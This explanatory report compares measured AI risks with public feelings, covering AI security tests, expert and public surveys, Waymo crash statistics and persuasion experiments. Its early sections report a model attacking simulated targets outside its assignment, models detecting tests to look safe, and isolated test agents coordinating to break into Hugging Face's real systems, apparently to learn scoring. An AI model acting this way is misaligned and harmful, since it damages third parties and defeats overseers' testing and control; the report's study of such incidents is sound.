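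The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. It also tests what models do without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes one such test of an OpenAI model before its release. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

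These tests measure hazard. The second test used simulated targets, and the testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. Estimating risk also requires knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how well real targets could defend themselves.

Suppose a model tested without its safeguards succeeds in 30% of attempts at some attack. If 1,000 people try to misuse it and the safeguards block 99% of them, ten get through and about three succeed. If the safeguards block only 90%, about 30 succeed, so the harm is ten times greater even though the test result is the same.

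Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 30 countries and international organisations support. It warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, so its developer wouldn't learn about the problem until later.

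### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of the cyber abilities of AI agents caused harm. These agents are programs that use a model to carry out many steps on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the real computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

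In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Testers can therefore no longer assume that a hazard becomes a risk only when someone wants to do harm. The invented example above depends on such a person, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The people running the test also created the exposure by giving capable agents a chance to reach a real target.

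One such event shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not how often to expect it. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar tests ended without a break-in and how many break-ins nobody noticed. A count of incidents is also a poor measure of severity, because under the database's rules an attack by 700 agents can count as one incident, and so can a legal letter that cites precedents that don't exist.

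### What experts expect

Researchers ask experts to estimate AI risks that can't be counted or tested directly. The broadest recent attempt is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years.

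They did this for two futures. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Carrying on as now (95% interval) | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
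| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

In the first future, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. An expert could expect a catastrophe with huge financial losses and no deaths, so these figures are not comparable with polls about human extinction.

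The estimates for individual risks cannot safely be combined because the risks overlap. A major cyberattack, for example, could count both as an attack and as a result of dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but overlapping risks are not independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate and warn against inferring one.

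The choice of experts may have pushed the numbers up. Some nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Except when naming their main concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who think a danger is serious are probably more likely to study it. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

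Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. In one of those tournaments, the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths, so part of the difference comes from the definition.

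The experts also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of individual answers. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent.

In an older survey, such disagreement pulled the mean well above the median. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4%, but the median was 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The median rose to 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. Depending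 on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability for people losing control of AI and reports that experts disagree about how likely this is. A government may find this more useful than an average that few experts hold, but it means the measured risk of the worst outcomes is a wide range rather than a single number. Public worry about these outcomes would fall clearly outside that range only if it were extremely high or extremely low.

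### Flat concern and rising capability

METR's time horizon for AI models grew about 200-fold in just under three years, between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. The unchanged share does not necessarily mean that the public has not noticed AI's progress.

The two figures can't support that conclusion because a share of the population can't grow 200-fold. Pew's question also measures only the balance between concern and excitement, and more capable AI gives people more reason for both.

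Pew asks about AI in daily life, whereas METR tests the newest models, mainly on software tasks that most people never do. Models that can complete longer tasks pose a greater hazard in some areas, but the self-harm estimates show that the rate of harm can fall as models improve.

Worry also depends on what people expected. Someone who believed in 2023 that AI would advance very quickly has not been surprised since then and has had no reason to become more worried. But the flat trend in worry doesn't show that people foresaw this progress. To find out whether the public misjudges a risk, pollsters would have to ask people how likely a particular harm is by a particular date, then wait to see whether it happens.

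### Asking experts and the public the same questions

For a 2025 comparison, Pew asked the same questions of about 1,000 experts in the United States and more than 5,000 other adults. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. Job losses from AI highly concerned 25% of experts and 56% of the public. About half of the experts (51%) were willing to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed this and related surveys in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

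The experts were not necessarily better informed than the public about everything. Nearly 80% of them thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. Many people use AI without realising it, for example when software chooses what they see online. But the experts may also have assumed that other people live much as they do. Wiblin, who describes himself as an insider, says nearly everyone he talks to about AI is out of touch with how the public feels.

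The public is more worried about AI than experts are, but expects it to improve more slowly. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel when AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Both groups may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task models can complete with 80% success in METR's tests doubles every 4.2 months. If that length was 70 minutes in February 2026, as in the illustration above, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, after about 2.8 doublings. This is a rough extrapolation, and ordinary workplace tasks may be harder for AI than METR's. The institute that ran the panel has also said that recent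 test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the public's forecast is even less accurate.

A person can worry about AI more than experts do and still expect slower progress. A customer service agent can fear that a chatbot will take over her job without believing that AI will soon do a programmer's whole day of work. An engineer may expect that soon and look forward to it.

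The results also depend on which experts researchers ask. Pew recruited people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, and they were much calmer than the public. The Delphi panel, which consisted largely of specialists in the risks and governance of AI, gave most of its 24 risks at least a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A newspaper could truthfully describe experts as relaxed or alarmed about AI, depending on which study it cited. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a serious chance of disaster.

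### Failures people notice and miss

Polls about AI in general can't show which dangers people would recognise in practice. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios, based on real incidents and personal anecdotes, about an imaginary chatbot. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks the chatbot for recipes. About half the participants saw only the situation and had to suggest what might go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, such as a recipe that included a cereal containing nuts.

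Participants who had to suggest a failure mostly thought of bad answers. About 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% described made-up information. Few mentioned deliberate misuse or how developers collect and use data, although both are common in published incidents. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based".

People evidently notice what they can check for themselves. A user may spot a false date in an answer but can't tell from it whether the developer took copyrighted books or private messages to train the model. Participants who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often than users did, perhaps because it was one of their reasons for not using the technology.

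When Li and colleagues asked about AI's overall impact, 43% of the answers were entirely positive, and participants who mentioned problems tended to name job losses, weaker critical thinking or environmental damage. After reading a scenario, participants also described injuries, financial losses and legal trouble, and they thought most of these were likely. A person who tells a pollster that AI is harmless may therefore still see the danger in relying on it for an allergy-safe meal.

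One limit of the study is that most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as users, which probably made them less likely to think of AI as a weapon. Another is that participants were unusually familiar with the technology. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. Less experienced people might notice different failures.

Participants and experts agreed more about AI's environmental harm than earlier research would suggest. Previous studies had not found it to be a major public concern, but about 12% of the participants mentioned AI's effect on the environment when explaining their views of its impact. The Delphi panel also included environmental harm among the five risks it gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, even with practical efforts to reduce them.

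### Misjudgement or different values

One explanation for the gap between experts and the public is that the public gets the facts wrong. In the scenario study, even regular users overlooked whole categories of failure. Most people also expect AI to improve much more slowly than recent trends suggest, and people in the Rutgers survey did little better than guessing on basic statements about AI. On this view, when public worry matches the danger, that is partly luck, because people are reacting to films, news stories and their own experience with chatbots. Yam reported that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

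The other explanation is that people care about things that expert estimates leave out. Many of those who answered Pew in their own words feared that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships. One teacher worried that children would no longer develop their own curiosity and creativity. The Delphi study measured severity in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none covered losing the ability to think for oneself or to form friendships.

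Control may also matter. Yam pointed out that people chose to use the internet and smartphones, whereas many can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Decades earlier, Slovic and his colleagues found that people judge a hazard partly by whether they take it on voluntarily. The Delphi experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing those risks. A person who can do little about a danger, and who distrusts those who can, has reason to feel less secure than someone with some control over the same danger.

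Distrust doesn't fully explain why the public is more worried than experts. In Pew's surveys, experts also doubted that governments or companies would regulate AI well, yet they were much less worried. And if developers are careless, the actual danger is higher, so a good estimate of risk should already include that. The Delphi panel did so in part by rating competition between developers as a separate risk. The remaining difference may come from who gains and who loses from AI. AI experts tend to have careers that benefit from the technology, and few work in jobs it may threaten, such as customer service.

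Both explanations are probably right, but about different questions. When AI will be able to do a day's work is a factual question, and the public's median forecast looks too late. Computer scientists have no special authority on how much it matters if children write fewer of their own stories, because that depends on values. Job losses raise both kinds of question. A survey could separate them by asking experts and the public how many jobs they expect AI to eliminate by a given year, and how bad they think that loss would be. If the groups gave similar numbers but judged the loss differently, more information about AI would do little to reduce their disagreement.

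## Self-driving cars, where harm can be counted

Driverless taxis allow a more direct comparison of felt security with measured risk than any other use of AI. They crash often enough for researchers to count, and pollsters have been asking Americans about their fear of self-driving vehicles for about a decade. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, because its competitors publish little or nothing about how far their cars travel. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

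### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

The usual measure is

crash rate = crashed vehicles / miles driven

Mileage is the measure of exposure that incident databases lack, and dividing by it allows for the growth of the fleet.

The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish. From 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required robotaxi companies to report almost any physical contact, though it raised the threshold in June 2025. Human drivers often don't report minor damage such as a scraped bumper. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property, and about 32% of those that injure someone, are never reported to police. Researchers therefore concentrate on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and some also raise the human figure to account for unreported crashes. If police record 68%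 of injury crashes, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68).

Location matters too, because cars crash more often per mile on dense city streets than in quiet suburbs. Waymo's researchers use police records from the counties where its cars operate, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the researchers can't match the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

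Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so it is easy to confuse the number of crashes per mile with how often each vehicle crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than these drivers, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash per 200 miles.

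### Waymo's results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76–98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

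Waymo's staff wrote this study and much of the other research on the company's safety, and Waymo supplied the mileage data. Peer reviewers check a paper's methods, but they don't audit a company's records. However, Waymo is legally required to report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes the data other researchers need to repeat the analysis.

Its website applies the same methods to the longer record, up to June 2026.

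| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 with injuries against an expected 169. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. A robotaxi can avoid pulling out in front of someone, but it can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

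Part of the difference could come from comparing new cars with old ones. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, tested this by also comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers of recent models. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for drivers in general and 90% lower than those for drivers of newer cars, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference.

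### An analysis from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

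Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The check is only partly independent, because the IIHS researchers had to use Waymo's mileage figures and two of them have written a guide to such studies with Waymo staff.

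The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Austin's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

San Francisco also shows how much depends on the human benchmark.

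| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| IIHS analysis, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 |

The human rate in Waymo's analysis is more than five times higher than the IIHS figure. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Even with the figures less favourable to Waymo from the two analyses, 0.67 for Waymo and 1.27 for humans, Waymo's rate is 47% lower. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence, and that uncertainty also applies to Waymo's claim in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury.

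Some critics object to comparing robotaxis with average drivers, who include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called the human standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues reply that it is legitimate to compare robotaxis either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Comparing them with how people actually drive suits a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but is less useful to a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take one instead of driving.

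Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars should not lower the rate of airbag deployments. That rate fell as much as the injury rate, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

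The comparisons also exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

### Expected, observed and fatal crashes

The figure for serious crashes comes from a short calculation. Human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, so over the distance Waymo drove they would have had

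0.21 × 271.3 = 57 crashes

Without rounding the rate, the expected number of serious crashes is about 58. Waymo reports 55 fewer, so its cars were in about three. A count that small can vary a good deal by chance. The usual 95% interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99% from the expected 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if there is a police report. If it had missed three serious crashes for lack of a report, the reduction would be 90%.

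Deaths are much rarer. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in that study. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

If human drivers would be expected to have E fatal crashes over some distance, the probability that they would have none is e^−E. For zero crashes to be convincing at the usual 95% level, this probability must fall to 2.5%, which requires E = 3.7. The distance is then

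3.7 / 0.022 = 168 million miles

Each fatal crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, raises the requirement.

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars | Expected human crashes needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | About 170 million |
| 1 | 5.6 | About 250 million |
| 2 | 7.2 | About 330 million |

These distances apply only once the number of deaths is known, and a study planned in advance would need more miles. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, a study would need about 1.1 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference. Human drivers would have about 25 fatal crashes over that distance.

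The benchmark may also be too high, because it includes faster roads than those Waymo mostly uses. If the human rate is lower, a test would need more miles. Waymo gives no separate fatality rate and says it hasn't yet driven far enough to test one. Its record on serious injuries suggests, but doesn't prove, that there will be fewer deaths.

### Fear of riding in self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in the 2025 survey, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) adds that 53% would not ride in one.

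| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hawkins reports in *Nearly 75 percent of Americans are too afraid to ride* that fear then rose by ten points after several well-publicised crashes. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* describes a jump in fear between 2022 and 2023 that is harder to explain.

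Fear has not followed the safety evidence. It was lowest in the table in 2022, and by the end of that year Waymo had driven less than a million miles without a driver. By January 2025 Waymo had driven about 50 million such miles with few injuries, but more people were afraid. Few of them had probably seen the crash rates, and most of Waymo's miles and the IIHS study came after January 2025. Robotaxis are also new, and passengers can't control them. Both factors tend to make people more afraid of a hazard than its safety record would suggest.

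In the 2018 survey, almost two-thirds of American adults also said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. Waymo now reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than its human benchmarks. The IIHS data can't confirm the result for cyclists because they include only three cyclist crashes, so the rate could be anywhere from about a third to almost four times the human rate.

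There is little evidence on whether riding in a robotaxi calms people. Matthew Conde, an official quoted by AAA Oregon/Idaho, has ridden in one and expects personal experience to ease some of the fear. Automotive Fleet reports that in an early AAA survey, drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust self-driving technology, but people who already trusted it may have been more willing to buy such cars. According to Waymo, reported stress fell from 86% to 43% among young interns who commuted in its cars. Waymo helped run that study, and a reliable ride to work could reduce stress even with a human driver.

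AAA's national figures combine answers from Phoenix residents, who can see robotaxis every day, with answers from people who have never seen one. A better test would be to survey people in similar cities before and after robotaxis arrive, asking riders and non-riders separately.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and then dragged her along the road, probably injuring her further. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. The department said that Cruise had not at first shown it footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and later reached a settlement with NHTSA for failing to report the crash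 fully. General Motors left the robotaxi business in 2024.

Comparisons of crash rates had no such effect. Chen and Shladover (2024) found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, but they had data on only about 750,000 Cruise miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a comparable rate because Cruise had not published enough mileage data.

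According to Teoh and colleagues, the Cruise accident and the Uber death were each enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a company's programme. For Cruise, the AAA figures don't show a national loss of confidence. AAA surveys people early each year, so the 68% who were afraid in 2023 answered before the accident, and the figure was slightly lower a few months after it. The accident may have changed opinion in San Francisco, or made people who were already afraid more fearful, without noticeably changing the national percentage.

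The regulators' reaction was more reasonable than the crash count might suggest. One accident is weak evidence of how often a fleet will injure people. But the measured risk of a robotaxi depends on what its operator reports, and a company that leaves out the worst part of one accident gives people reason to doubt its other reports. A low crash rate doesn't remove that doubt if it is calculated from the same company's reports.

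Waymo has also faced opposition after individual incidents. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests after Waymo cars killed animals, and San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called for letting residents vote on whether robotaxis could operate in their communities. Human injury rates don't include animals, so people who care about animals were not necessarily misreading the statistics.

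### Unwarranted fear and frontier models

A person in San Francisco who avoids Waymo because she thinks it is more likely to injure her than an average human driver is almost certainly mistaken. She feels less secure than the measured risk warrants, and the mistake can get her hurt if she takes a more dangerous ride instead. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, argues in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

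This conclusion doesn't apply to everyone who told AAA they were afraid. The survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for most of Waymo's competitors. A cautious person could reasonably refuse a ride from an operator with no published record but accept one from Waymo.

Frontier models lack most of what makes the comparison possible. Robotaxis can be compared with human drivers, who have long done the same job on the same streets and have a known crash rate. Frontier models do many jobs, some of which no person could do, and their catastrophic harms have no past frequency. Even for cars, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to estimate the rate of fatal crashes, each of which usually kills only a few people. Regulators can also take a dangerous fleet off the road within weeks, as California did with Cruise, but they could not recall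 a model whose weights had been stolen and copied.

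## Experiments on what changes people's feelings about AI

Polls can show that Americans became more worried about AI after ChatGPT appeared, but not that ChatGPT was the cause. Experiments are better at isolating causes. Researchers randomly assign people to see different headlines, arguments or labels, then compare the groups' answers. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to attribute to chance most likely comes from what people saw.

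### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction from AI distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

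One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In the third experiment, they rated all three.

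These were the effects of the headlines about existential risk:

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
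| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

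The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the change was modest. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point and the rest not changing. Ratings of present harms mostly rose slightly or didn't clearly change. The exception was the second experiment, where readers thought present harms would matter less, but that result narrowly missed significance and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

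This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers. But an experiment with five headlines can't test whether legislators and funders will shift time and money towards speculative dangers, as critics also fear.

The experiments also provide less evidence about fear than some accounts suggest, because the ratings measure perceived risk, not anxiety. The University of Zurich, the researchers' own university, wrote in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the texts "amplified fears". Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI in the second experiment, but the main article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

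### An evening at Harvard

Hearing an hour of argument about AI might change more people's minds than reading five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and the study, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, his co-author on the study, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

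About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

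| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, and their confidence in their estimates also rose most. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of this pattern even if familiarity made no difference. The result for experts is based on two people.

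The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour of discussing something else. People who had just heard a case for alarm may have felt some pressure to agree with it, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced.

The audience was unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. At most, the study suggests that an event like this can persuade people who are interested enough to attend. It does not show how long the change lasts or how the talk would affect people who would not have attended.

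### Telling focus groups about Hugging Face

By the summer of 2026, campaigners could cite a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious tests persuasive messages for clients and has run its dial tests online since 2020.

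The report names no client, but its purpose is clearer because it sets out a script that could win support for AI safety rules from both conservatives and liberals. The script starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to emerging and future dangers, and ends with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises.

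In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

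The size of this effect is unknown. The report doesn't include dial scores or the number of participants, and there was no control group. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. The second version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had scored poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. A proper test would randomly assign people to scripts that were identical except for the passage on Hugging Face.

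Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Liberals in the second round also liked the policies, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that officials would enforce them competently. One woman asked who would regulate the regulators. People with these doubts could support every policy without feeling safer.

Outside a focus group, people hear about an incident from politicians and commentators who disagree about what it means. In the opinion piece *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor at The American Conservative argues that the Hugging Face incident should have alerted people to the danger of AI but has instead reduced their collective ability to deal with it. He describes a growing consensus on the right that fear of AI is foolish or dishonest. Conservatives may be easier to persuade when they hear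 only a carefully written script than when they also hear from their own side.

### The dispute over extinction messages

Warnings of extinction can change people's beliefs without getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want public pressure for AI regulation should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation and the others for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want a public movement, so they ask which messages would build one.

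Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of runaway progress feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers took all three reasons from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these reasons apply to messages about AI.

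One experiment ranked 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and respondents chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs came first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

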